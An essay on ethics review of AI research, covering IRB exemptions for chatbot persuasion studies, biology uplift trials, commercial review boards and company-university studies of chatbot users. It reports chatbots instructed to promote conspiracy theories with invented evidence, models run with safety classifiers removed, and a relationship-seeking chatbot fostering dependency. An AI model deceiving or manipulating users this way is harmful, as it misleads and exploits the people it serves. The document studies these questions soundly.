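An American university project took a greater risk with participants' beliefs, and its review board found it exempt. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. In three of the experiments, the researchers explicitly allowed the chatbots to invent evidence.

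In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective as the version without safeguards in both directions. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points.

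The consent form warned people that the information they saw might not be accurate. Everyone who completed a conversation in which the AI argued for a conspiracy theory then read that it might have lied to them, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory after this correction was 5.8 points lower than at the start. The first conversation had also made people more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, but the researchers measured that only before the correction, so it is less clear that the correction reversed this effect.

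MIT's committee found all four experiments exempt. Costello and colleagues don't say which exemption it used, but it was most likely the one for benign behavioral interventions, because the conversations were short and the participants were adults who had agreed to take part. It is more debatable whether persuading someone, even for ten minutes, that the moon landing was faked is harmless. The decision makes more sense if the committee took the correction into account, though the exemption doesn't require one.

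Two other American boards, at Yale and Columbia, made similar decisions, finding *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) exempt. The researchers told participants in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, and set up a system that immediately alerted the research team to unsafe exchanges.

An American university might therefore have found AISI's petition study exempt too. The main obstacle would have been the chatbots' hidden purpose. The exemption covers deception only if participants have agreed to it in advance, so a warning like the one at Yale and Columbia could have helped. This kind of persuasion also appears to fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

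The American researchers were more cautious about consequences outside the experiment. Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts because they thought it would be unethical to get people to publish support for conspiracy theories. A petition for a lawful cause is far less objectionable than a false conspiracy theory, so both teams' choices can be reasonable. But people who sign a petition may be acting on false claims too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that participants could barely tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims. This is a good reason to correct false claims after persuasion studies, even when nobody told the chatbot to lie.

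### Expertise and independence

AISI has good reasons to have its own reviewers. A board that sees many AI experiments can learn which risks to look for, and it may decide faster than a university committee that meets on a fixed schedule. However, the approval statements give no application or decision dates, so they don't show how much time AISI saves.

The companionship study shows why reviewers need expertise. Researchers altered a language model's internal workings to vary how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship with the user, and had about 2,000 people talk to it every weekday for four weeks. A reviewer needed to understand that the alterations would persist even if a user asked the chatbot to behave differently, and that harm might appear only after weeks of use.

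The researchers gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, weekly educational material, and an extensive explanation at the end with further resources. They found that the relationship-seeking chatbot had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. But they estimated that for every 23 people who used it instead of a colder version, one more developed a pattern that suggested dependency, wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Both Oxford's committee and AISI's reviewers approved this study.

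Internal review is weakest on independence. AISI lists Chris Summerfield as its research director, and Summerfield co-wrote the petition study, the contest with expert persuaders and the 2025 persuasion study. If board members work under Summerfield, they may find it awkward to reject the director's experiments. The Common Rule gives NIST's IRB some protection from such pressure, including an outside member and a rule that officials cannot overrule a rejection. No general British statute gives an internal government board the same protection.

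University committees aren't fully independent either. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, their members generally come from a particular department or institution. The Oxford committee that reviewed AISI's studies is a departmental committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, where some of the researchers also work. Still, its members and AISI's board have different employers, and the government can't simply tell the committee to approve a study.

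It would be sensible for AISI to seek outside approval whenever a study hides something important from participants or affects anything outside the experiment. It had such approval for the month-long companionship study and for the study that concealed whether people were talking to an AI. A second review would have been especially useful for the petition study, which hid the chatbots' purpose and added real signatures to political campaigns. The lack of university approval doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, since a university can rely on another institution's review.

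When AISI passes research money to another institution, that institution is usually responsible for reviewing the work. For example, a University of Cambridge job advertisement describes a project on how local authorities can govern AI, funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, through AISI. The project includes surveys and workshops. British research councils generally make the university responsible for obtaining any ethical approval, so a Cambridge committee would review these activities instead of AISI's board. A company or charity funded by AISI may have no ethics committee, in which case whether anyone reviews its experiments depends largely on the terms of the grant.

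## Trials of whether chatbots help novices with biology

An organization without an ethics committee can hire one, as Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 2025 for an uplift trial. The trial tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that could also be useful to someone making a biological weapon. Uplift trials can resemble both product tests and research. AI companies use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, but the researchers also assign people to groups at random, score their performance, and often publish findings that apply to more than one product.

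### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The chatbots ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The trial lasted eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus.

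The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), as did five without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

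That range includes both a slight hindrance and a doubling of success. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished them, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore weak evidence that chatbots made no difference, though it is better evidence that they didn't make most beginners competent virologists in two months.

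Chatbots helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The laboratory trial's result is also dated. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization where one of the trial's senior authors works, calls it a snapshot of mid-2025. By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors".

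Active Site paid for the trial with grants from Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies that made the chatbots. None of this is federal money, so the Common Rule almost certainly didn't apply. Active Site still had Advarra, a commercial IRB, approve the study plan and every amendment. Hong and colleagues give the approval number but don't say whether the full board or a single reviewer handled the study, how Advarra rated the risk, or whether it demanded changes.

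All participants gave written consent before the study began. The recruitment and consent materials emphasized that people could decline or withdraw without penalty and would still be paid for time already spent. Participants earned an hourly wage plus a bonus for completing the protocol. A review board would want to know the size of the bonus, because a large one could keep people in the laboratory when they would rather leave.

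### Why an uplift trial is harder to call product testing

To find out what a chatbot adds, researchers in an uplift trial measure how well people perform with and without it, so they are collecting information about those people. Under the Common Rule, Active Site's participants would therefore have been human subjects, even on the from/about test that excludes many raters. A company that red-teams its own chatbot, by contrast, can argue that it is collecting information about the chatbot and not about the red-teamers.

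The trial by Hong and colleagues also clearly had a general purpose, since it tested models from three companies and was meant to inform policy on AI and biology. It would not have qualified for the exemption for benign behavioral interventions, which must be brief, because it lasted eight weeks. The exemption also covers only information that people give in speech, in writing or on a recording, and the researchers scored laboratory samples.

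A similar trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory would have needed IRB review because the Department of Energy, which funds the laboratory, has adopted the Common Rule. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which Los Alamos employees without laboratory experience attempted a biology task, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Unlike Active Site's recruits, these employees may also have found it hard to turn down a study that their employer was running.

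### What earlier trials disclosed

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 got a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had up to five hours to answer five research questions in writing. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

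Participants in OpenAI's study gave informed consent "as part of the Gryphon Scientific IRB process". Gryphon, a biosecurity consultancy, also designed the questions, trained the participants and supplied the experts who graded the answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether Gryphon had its own review board or hired an outside one. If the board was Gryphon's own, it was reviewing work its employer was contracted to do.

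For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the nonprofit research organization RAND had 45 researchers play attackers in 15 teams of three. Each team spent seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, writing a plan for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. In the main comparison, which covered 12 teams, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference well within what chance could produce. RAND paid for the work from gifts and its own income.

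Mouton and colleagues mention neither an IRB nor consent. They describe the participants as expert red-teamers, and 27 of the 45 worked for RAND and the other 18 for Gryphon, so RAND may have regarded them as members of the research team. That view is reasonable, since such people do planning and analysis for a living. But RAND randomly assigned the teams and compared their scores, and one of its main findings was about the participants themselves. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a language model. If a federal grant had paid for the exercise, RAND would have struggled to argue that it involved no human subjects.

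Anthropic's trials are the closest to product testing. In *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarizes one that Anthropic reported in a 2025 system card. Contractors in groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The summary describes the method, participants and grading but does not mention ethics review or consent.

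| Trial | People | Ethics review disclosed | Consent disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Advarra approved the plan and all amendments | Written, with freedom to withdraw |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | A "Gryphon Scientific IRB process" | Informed consent from everyone |
| Mouton and colleagues | 45 researchers from RAND and Gryphon | None | None |
| Anthropic's 2025 trial, as summarized by the Future of Life Institute | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | None in the summary | None in the summary |

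Anthropic could say that it only wanted to know how to release one model, and with so few participants the claim is plausible. But it has continued to run such trials, and its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two. In one, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, people using the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. Comparing two versions of a company's own product looks more like testing than Active Site's trial does. That defense becomes weaker if the company uses a series of such trials to study how people's abilities change as models improve.

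### Hiring a review board

A commercial IRB reviews other organizations' studies for a fee. Most of the work comes from drug and device companies, whose trials often run at dozens of hospitals and might otherwise need approval from each hospital's board. The customer submits the study plan, consent form, recruitment advertisements and details about the researchers. The board applies the same criteria as a university's IRB. Large commercial boards meet several times a week, so they can often answer faster than a university.

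Customers pay for the review whether or not the board approves the plan, and they return to the board whenever they want to change it. Active Site had reason to return on the second day of the trial, when it added an easier standard for moving on from the introductory task because so few participants were passing.

If the Common Rule covers a study, the study cannot go ahead when a commercial IRB refuses to approve it. For a privately funded study outside the rule, the IRB's power comes from its contract and from the customer's need for approval. If Advarra had refused to approve Active Site's trial, Active Site could have run it anyway without breaking the Common Rule, but it could not then have said that an IRB had approved the trial.

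A sponsor might pay for a review that no federal rule requires for several practical reasons. Medical journals generally expect authors to say whether an ethics committee assessed their research, and IRBs don't approve studies retroactively, so a team that may want to publish has to decide whether to seek review before it starts. Universities and funders may refuse to take part without approval. If a participant gets hurt and sues, approval helps the sponsor show that it took reasonable care, though it doesn't settle the case. Insurers may also make approval a condition of covering a trial. These reasons are strong for a laboratory study that recruits students and publishes its methods, but much weaker for a two-day exercise that a company reports in a few paragraphs of a system card.

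Critics object that commercial boards depend on the people they are supposed to restrain, because a board that often rejects studies may lose customers to one that approves them. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested this by making up a surgical gel and a company to sell it, then sending a plan for a human trial to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, but Coast IRB approved it. The Food and Drug Administration had considered requiring sponsors to tell a board about previous reviews, which would have made it harder to shop around for approval, but it dropped the idea in 2006.

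Defenders reply that a large board has many customers and can do without any one of them, while a reputation for carelessness could ruin it. Coast, for example, closed within months of the test. They add that university boards also have a conflict of interest, because their employers want the grants and publications that research brings. Both replies have some merit. Active Site was surely a minor customer for Advarra, so Advarra's board members had less reason to fear offending it than a government board has to fear offending its own research director. The criticism would become more serious if a few AI companies began regularly sending uplift trials to a board that specialized in them.

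### The risks to participants

An IRB reviewing an uplift trial has to consider laboratory safety first. Active Site gave participants safety training but didn't show them how to use the equipment, because it wanted to see how beginners manage alone. The materials were either non-pathogenic or had tested negative for human pathogens, and the trial had a separate biosafety committee. Chatbots add an unusual hazard, since a beginner may follow bad advice without recognizing it. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently gave wrong answers on one task. A board could reasonably ask who would step in if a chatbot recommended something unsafe.

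Participants' reputations could also suffer if a future employer or immigration officer learned that they had spent a summer practicing skills associated with making viruses, or had written a plan for a terrorist attack. Active Site used participant codes and pseudonyms, but it also logged chats, searches and application use. A leak linking those logs to names would be worse than a leak of most survey answers.

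What participants learn can help or harm them. Active Site's participants may have gained useful laboratory skills. RAND's participants spent weeks imagining themselves as mass murderers, which could cause the moral injury that researchers worry about in red-teamers. OpenAI's participants had to pass a criminal background check and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the biologists among them had to hand over their phones and work under supervision. OpenAI took these precautions mainly to protect the public, but they also burden participants, so a board can weigh them. It would also want the nondisclosure agreement to leave people free to complain to the board or talk to a doctor.

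### The risks a board leaves aside

The greatest danger in an uplift trial is that someone outside the trial might eventually get hurt. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, IRBs should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they consider. The rule's example is the effect of research on public policy.

The instruction is clear for published findings. If a trial shows that chatbots are especially useful at one stage of making a weapon, an IRB may count the importance of that finding in the trial's favor, because the same provision tells it to compare the risks to subjects with the importance of the expected knowledge. But it may not hold the possibility that a terrorist reads the paper against the trial. This asymmetry is sensible for most research. It stops a committee of professors and local residents from blocking a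 study of policing or welfare because they dislike what politicians might do with the results. An IRB also has no special ability to predict terrorism.

The skills that participants take home are a less obvious case. If a participant later used them to hurt people, that would arguably be a long-range effect of applying knowledge gained in the research. Even without the instruction to disregard such effects, the board would have trouble weighing the danger to the victims, because the section concerns risks to subjects and the victims would not be subjects. The board could consider the consequences for the participant, such as coming under suspicion, but this would be an oddly indirect way to address the danger to others.

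The instruction applies only to IRBs, so others can still consider risks to the public. OpenAI gave each of its five questions a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. It also limited the number of participants because each repetition of the trial would expose a new group to dangerous information. Active Site consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorized publication.

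This advisory board did work that an IRB is told not to do, but nothing in the Common Rule governs who sits on such a board. Two of Active Site's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on it. An industry body therefore had a say in whether to publish a trial of its members' products. Active Site had registered the trial publicly before it began, which would have made withholding the results awkward. Even so, it would be better to keep funders off any panel that can block publication.

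A sponsor outside the Common Rule could also ask a commercial IRB to consider long-range effects, since the rule's limits would apply only if the sponsor or the board adopted them. The board would need members who understand biosecurity, and it would have to keep its review of long-range effects separate from its usual review, so that a promising result for national security wasn't used to excuse treating participants badly.

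### Applying the 2026 guidelines

The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, contain 33 recommendations for trials like these. On ethics, they recommend that researchers obtain and report IRB approval, explain how they will log and process participants' data, check that participants understand what they are agreeing to, and let them consent separately to different uses of their data. They also recommend recording harms in both groups with the same instruments and treating uneven dropout as a possible warning sign. Active Site followed part of this advice by reporting its approval and asking both groups about frustration and effort, which were similar across the groups.

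The study by Hong and colleagues did less well on conflicts of interest. The guidelines recommend that researchers explicitly flag any support from companies whose products they evaluate, including free access to models. Hong and colleagues name the Frontier Model Forum as a funder and thank employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with the study's design and operations, but they declare no competing interests. Readers can find these connections in the paper, but they need to know what the Forum is.

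Some of the recommendations suit a trial of coding assistants better than one about biological weapons. Under the guidelines, researchers should share all their materials, including prompts and grading criteria, but OpenAI had good reason to withhold its questions. The guidelines also suggest offering the control group access to the AI afterwards, which would be unwise if the trial used a version without safeguards. Their list of harms includes lost skills, overreliance and psychological effects, but not dangerous knowledge.

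The statistical advice creates a similar problem. For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005, while Active Site used 0.05. Without other changes to the design, the stricter threshold would have raised the number of people Active Site needed, before allowing for dropouts, from about 150 to between 260 and 290. A larger trial gives a more reliable answer, but it also trains more people. OpenAI ran a smaller trial, which could detect only very large effects.

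The guidelines state that nobody has yet validated the framework, and they call for expert review before anyone uses it to design studies or set policy. For biology trials, the reviewers should at least add an exception for hazardous materials and let an independent specialist inspect what the researchers can't publish.

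## Studies of users run by companies and universities together

When a company and a university study the company's users together, the university has promised to review its research on people, but the Common Rule often doesn't bind the company. Whether anyone reviews the study can therefore depend on which partner does which task. The best-known dispute over such a study predates chatbots.

### Facebook's changes to the News Feed

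For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that users see when they open the site, for 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student. They wanted to know whether moods spread through text alone, between people who aren't talking to each other.

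Software classified posts as positive or negative by their words. Facebook then hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each targeted post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden each time the person loaded the feed. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. People could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages.

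Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest of these differences was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. The researchers also measured words rather than moods, so the experiment is weak evidence that anyone felt worse.

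Kramer and his coauthors wrote that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that users gave informed consent by accepting the policy when they joined. This did not meet the Common Rule's standard for informed consent, because nobody told the users that they were in a study, what it was for or how to decline. No IRB considered whether to waive the consent requirement.

Cornell gave two reasons for not reviewing the experiment. The researchers told *PNAS* that Cornell's IRB had placed the project outside the university's program because Facebook had conducted it "for internal purposes". On June 30, 2014, after a public outcry, Cornell said in a statement, partly quoted in Know Your Meme's *Facebook Emotional Contagion Experiment*, that Hancock had seen only results and no identifiable data about individuals, and so was not directly engaged in human research. The second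 reason is stronger. The first is poor, since work done for internal purposes can still be research, and this paper was about human emotion in general.

*PNAS* did not retract the paper. Its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook had no obligation to do so and the rule didn't prevent the authors from using Facebook's data. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. Facebook later set up an internal review process.

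### When an institution is engaged in research

Cornell's second reason relies on the federal concept of an engaged institution, which is one whose staff take part in a study closely enough that its own review duties apply. HHS's *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions* dates from 2008, but HHS still publishes it and last reviewed the page in June 2026. The guidance is not binding, and HHS wrote it for research that the department conducts or supports.

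An institution is generally engaged if its employees or agents do any of the following for the study:

- obtain data about the subjects by intervening or interacting with them;
- obtain identifiable private information about the subjects;
- obtain the subjects' informed consent.

Students, contractors and volunteers can count as agents. An institution that receives an HHS award for the study is also engaged, even if another institution does all the work with people. Engaged institutions need an assurance and IRB approval. Institutions that aren't engaged need neither, and OHRP's training text *Institutional Oversight of Human Research* confirms that no IRB has to review their part of the work.

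Analyzing coded records, in which a number or symbol replaces each name, usually doesn't make an institution engaged in the research. Another institution in the study must keep the key to the codes, and the analysts must not be able to readily work out who anyone is, for example because both sides have agreed never to release the key. Writing a paper about the study or giving identifiable records to another institution doesn't make an institution engaged either, but receiving identifiable records generally does.

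HHS applies these tests only to non-exempt research on human subjects, and it requires at least one institution in every such project to be engaged. In federally supported research, at least one institution is therefore always responsible for having the study reviewed, and the tests determine which. Universities also use the tests for privately funded work, where the partner may be a company with no duty to have the study reviewed. If the university isn't engaged in such a study, nobody has to review it.

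Cornell's conclusion was defensible on these tests. According to the paper, Kramer alone ran the experiment and analyzed the data, while all three authors designed it and wrote it up. The shared design work complicates that conclusion, because HHS counts "orchestrating environmental events or social interactions" as intervention, and someone who helps plan which posts people will see has contributed to that. But the guidance refers to institutions whose own staff or agents intervene, and Facebook's engineers were not working for Cornell.

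Two corrections bear on Cornell's regulatory obligations. *PNAS* first listed Guillory under the University of California, San Francisco, where Guillory later moved, and then corrected the affiliation to Cornell. If engagement depends on whose agent a researcher was during the study, Cornell had to answer for both academics. Cornell had also announced that the study had outside funding. It withdrew this, and its spokesman John Carberry said that neither academic had requested or received any, according to Transcend Media Service's *Facebook Denies Emotion Contagion Study Had Government and Military Ties*. If Cornell had held a federal grant for the experiment, the Common Rule would have applied, and under HHS's approach Cornell would have been engaged no matter who altered the feeds.

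### Moving one questionnaire

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know whether a warmer personality makes people lonelier. It gives 10,000 users a warm version and 10,000 the ordinary one for a month, without telling them, and then surveys everyone about loneliness. It replaces the names with codes, promises in writing never to release the key, and sends the coded answers to a professor, who analyzes them and writes the paper with the company. The study has no federal funding, but the professor's university applies the Common Rule to all its research.

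The study is not exempt, because it lasts a month, which is not brief, and the users haven't agreed to it. But no IRB has to review it, because the university is not engaged in the research. Its professor only receives coded records and co-authors the paper.

Now suppose the professor sends out the questionnaire, because people may answer a university more frankly than a company. Nothing else changes, and the company still keeps the names. Administering a questionnaire is interaction, so the university is now engaged and its IRB has to approve the work. Other tasks would have different results:

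| Task the professor takes on | Is the university engaged? |
|---|---|
| Suggesting the question and helping with the design | Probably not |
| Analyzing coded answers without the key | No |
| Telling users about the study and whom to contact | No |
| Asking users for their consent | Yes |
| Sending the questionnaire or interviewing users | Yes |
| Receiving answers with names attached | Yes |

The month with the warmer chatbot, which the company runs in both versions, is more likely to harm participants than the questionnaire is. HHS requires the IRB to review only the part of the study in which its institution is engaged, but the board may review the whole study. A careful board would do so here, because it can't sensibly judge a questionnaire about loneliness without knowing what the company has done to the people answering it.

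### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied a similar question with participants' consent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study and earned $100 each.

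On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but socialized slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, but the differences were a few hundredths of a point on four- or five-point scales. People who used the chatbot longest tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so the researchers can't tell whether heavy use caused this or unhappy people used the chatbot more.

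OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained approval from WCG, a commercial IRB. Participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data and conversations. The consent form and every survey included mental health resources, and the researchers monitored for extreme use. OpenAI removed personal details that participants had accidentally disclosed before it sent the text and audio to MIT. Even with those details removed, MIT would have been engaged in human subjects research, because its researchers helped run a trial that questioned participants every day.

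*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, alongside the trial, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations from ordinary users. The classifiers looked for signs such as loneliness, dependence and affection toward the chatbot. OpenAI compared especially heavy users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with a random sample of that mode's users. Most of the heavy users rarely or never showed these signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI also surveyed users through an optional pop-up and received 4,076 responses.

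Phang and colleagues describe the trial as IRB-approved but report no approval for the analysis of ordinary users. OpenAI's researchers did that analysis themselves. MIT's researchers advised on the survey questions, which wouldn't make MIT engaged under HHS's tests. The users whose conversations OpenAI classified hadn't volunteered for a study, and Phang and colleagues rely on privacy protections instead. No person read the conversations, and OpenAI kept only the resulting labels for the study.

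These protections are valuable, but they don't make the data anonymous. OpenAI tied the labels and survey answers to internal user IDs to follow people over time and compare their self-reports with their behavior. A label suggesting that a particular account holder is lonely or dependent is sensitive, even if only software has seen the conversation. If the Common Rule had bound OpenAI, the analysis would probably have counted as human subjects research, and the exemption for reused data would have been a poor fit, because OpenAI could trace the labels to account holders. An IRB might well have approved the work and waived consent for the conversations, but it would have wanted the pop-up to say that OpenAI would link the answers to the person's chats.

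Phang and colleagues distinguish between observing people and experimenting on them. They believe that users should be informed of, and opt in to, any experiment relating to emotional well-being. Under that principle, Facebook would have had to get consent from the 689,003 users in its experiment first. The distinction is reasonable because an experiment can change how someone feels, while an analysis of old conversations mainly threatens privacy. It does not settle who should review the privacy risks.

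### How people use ChatGPT

Six months later, Harvard's IRB did approve an analysis of ChatGPT conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onward and took one message from each. Software removed personal details before language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose. For a subset of about 130,000 users, the researchers also compared the messages with broad job and education categories drawn from publicly available data.

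Nonwork messages grew from 53 percent of the total in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. Only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, though that would be about 50 million messages a day at the June 2025 volume.

Nobody asked these users whether they wanted to take part. Chatterji and colleagues say that no member of the team saw any message's content and that all the analyses complied with OpenAI's privacy policy. They excluded people who had opted out of having their messages used to train models, people who gave their age as under 18, and deleted conversations. Their claim to have complied with the policy is more modest than the Facebook paper's claim, since compliance is not the same as consent. Excluding people who had opted out of training was considerate,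 but that setting is an imperfect guide to what people think about research, and many users have probably never looked at it.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents the study as the work of OpenAI economists and Harvard economist David Deming. The paper lists Harvard affiliations for two more authors, who were also at OpenAI. Another author, Aaron Chatterji, was at both OpenAI and Duke University. The acknowledgments mention approval from Harvard but not from Duke. Duke's approval may not have been needed, because Duke would be engaged in the research only if Chatterji was acting on its behalf.

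Harvard might have been able to argue, as Cornell did, that it wasn't engaged in the research, because its researchers saw categories instead of messages and OpenAI held the accounts. The two researchers who belonged to both institutions would have complicated that argument, because they might have had access to more as OpenAI staff. The study still went to Harvard's IRB. The approval, as reported, covers "this study" but doesn't specify whether the board waived consent, found the work exempt or asked for changes. The board had no say over how OpenAI collects and stores conversations, or over similar analyses the company does without Harvard.

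### One board for several institutions

When several institutions are engaged in the same study, each normally needs its own IRB's approval. A written reliance agreement lets one institution instead accept the review of another's IRB, known as the board of record. The Common Rule has required a single IRB since 2020 for most federally funded studies at more than one American site. Other studies may use one if the institutions agree.

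*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) reports a study of this kind that nobody was required to run. Instructors built AI tools for their own courses, such as tutors and simulated clients, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or one term later. The trial involved 7,200 students over three semesters. Scores on exams where students couldn't use AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with no detectable change in engagement or satisfaction.

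The University of Michigan's IRB was the board of record, and ten other universities signed agreements to rely on it. The remaining eight reviewed the trial themselves, including Yale, two universities in Hong Kong and India, and Northwestern, which employed two of the trial's leaders. The researchers therefore needed nine reviews instead of 19. Michigan and Northwestern funded the trial, so the federal requirement for a single IRB didn't apply.

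Every student in a class had the same access to the AI tools, whether or not they agreed to share data for research. In classes that were using the tools, instructors removed the individual exam and engagement scores of students who refused, but class averages still included everyone. An average of 79 percent of students agreed, though in a quarter of the classes 60 percent or fewer did. Students could keep their own records out of the research, but they couldn't avoid being in a class that the researchers had randomly assigned to a new way of teaching.

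Google's Rapid Innovation Team helped build the platform for this trial, on which many of the tools could run. But the universities collected the data and kept it on a server at Michigan, so the sensitive work took place where IRBs already had authority. OpenAI and MIT achieved similar oversight by having a single commercial board review their whole trial, including OpenAI's part. Other companies that want to work with universities could also use a commercial board instead of setting up their own.

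### Keeping the sensitive step in-house

Critics of joint studies say that a company can avoid review by doing the sensitive step itself and giving its academic partners only the results. The partners get a publication, and the company gets a university's credibility. The experts quoted in Relias Media's *Special Report* saw the Facebook study as a gray area because a company outside the federal rules had worked with researchers from a university subject to them.

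The cases show that the charge is right about what the rules permit:

| Study | What happened to users | Did researchers ask them? | Ethics review reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Cornell | Facebook hid some friends' posts | No | Cornell decided that none was needed |
| OpenAI and MIT, trial | Assigned voices and topics for 28 days | Yes | WCG |
| OpenAI and MIT, ordinary users | Software labeled emotional signs, and some users answered a survey | For the survey only | None |
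| Chatterji and colleagues | Software labeled topics and purposes | No | Harvard's IRB |

The studies in the last two rows, both published by OpenAI in 2025, used software to classify the conversations of people who hadn't been asked. The more sensitive study looked for loneliness and dependence and linked its findings to individual accounts, but the researchers report an IRB's approval only for the other, which covered homework, recipes and emails. Harvard's researchers worked on the analysis for that study, while MIT's only advised on some questions for the more sensitive one. This resembles the gap in review that opens when two teams divide a study of crowdworkers between them.

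It is much harder to show that companies arrange their work this way to escape review. A company that keeps identifiable conversations to itself is also protecting its users' privacy, and it would be perverse to send a professor millions of private chats just to trigger IRB review. The same conduct serves both motives, so HHS's tests can't distinguish them. A privately funded company also doesn't need a professor's help to escape the Common Rule, because it could do the entire study alone and publish nothing.

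Some bioethicists have defended joint research. Eric Meslin told Relias Media that virtually every social platform was probably doing something similar, and that attacking Facebook could "drive research underground". Michelle Meyer and others argued in *Nature* that the "vitriolic criticism" could discourage valuable research, as IU McKinney School of Law reported. On this view, work done with an academic partner gets at least some scrutiny, where it would otherwise get none.

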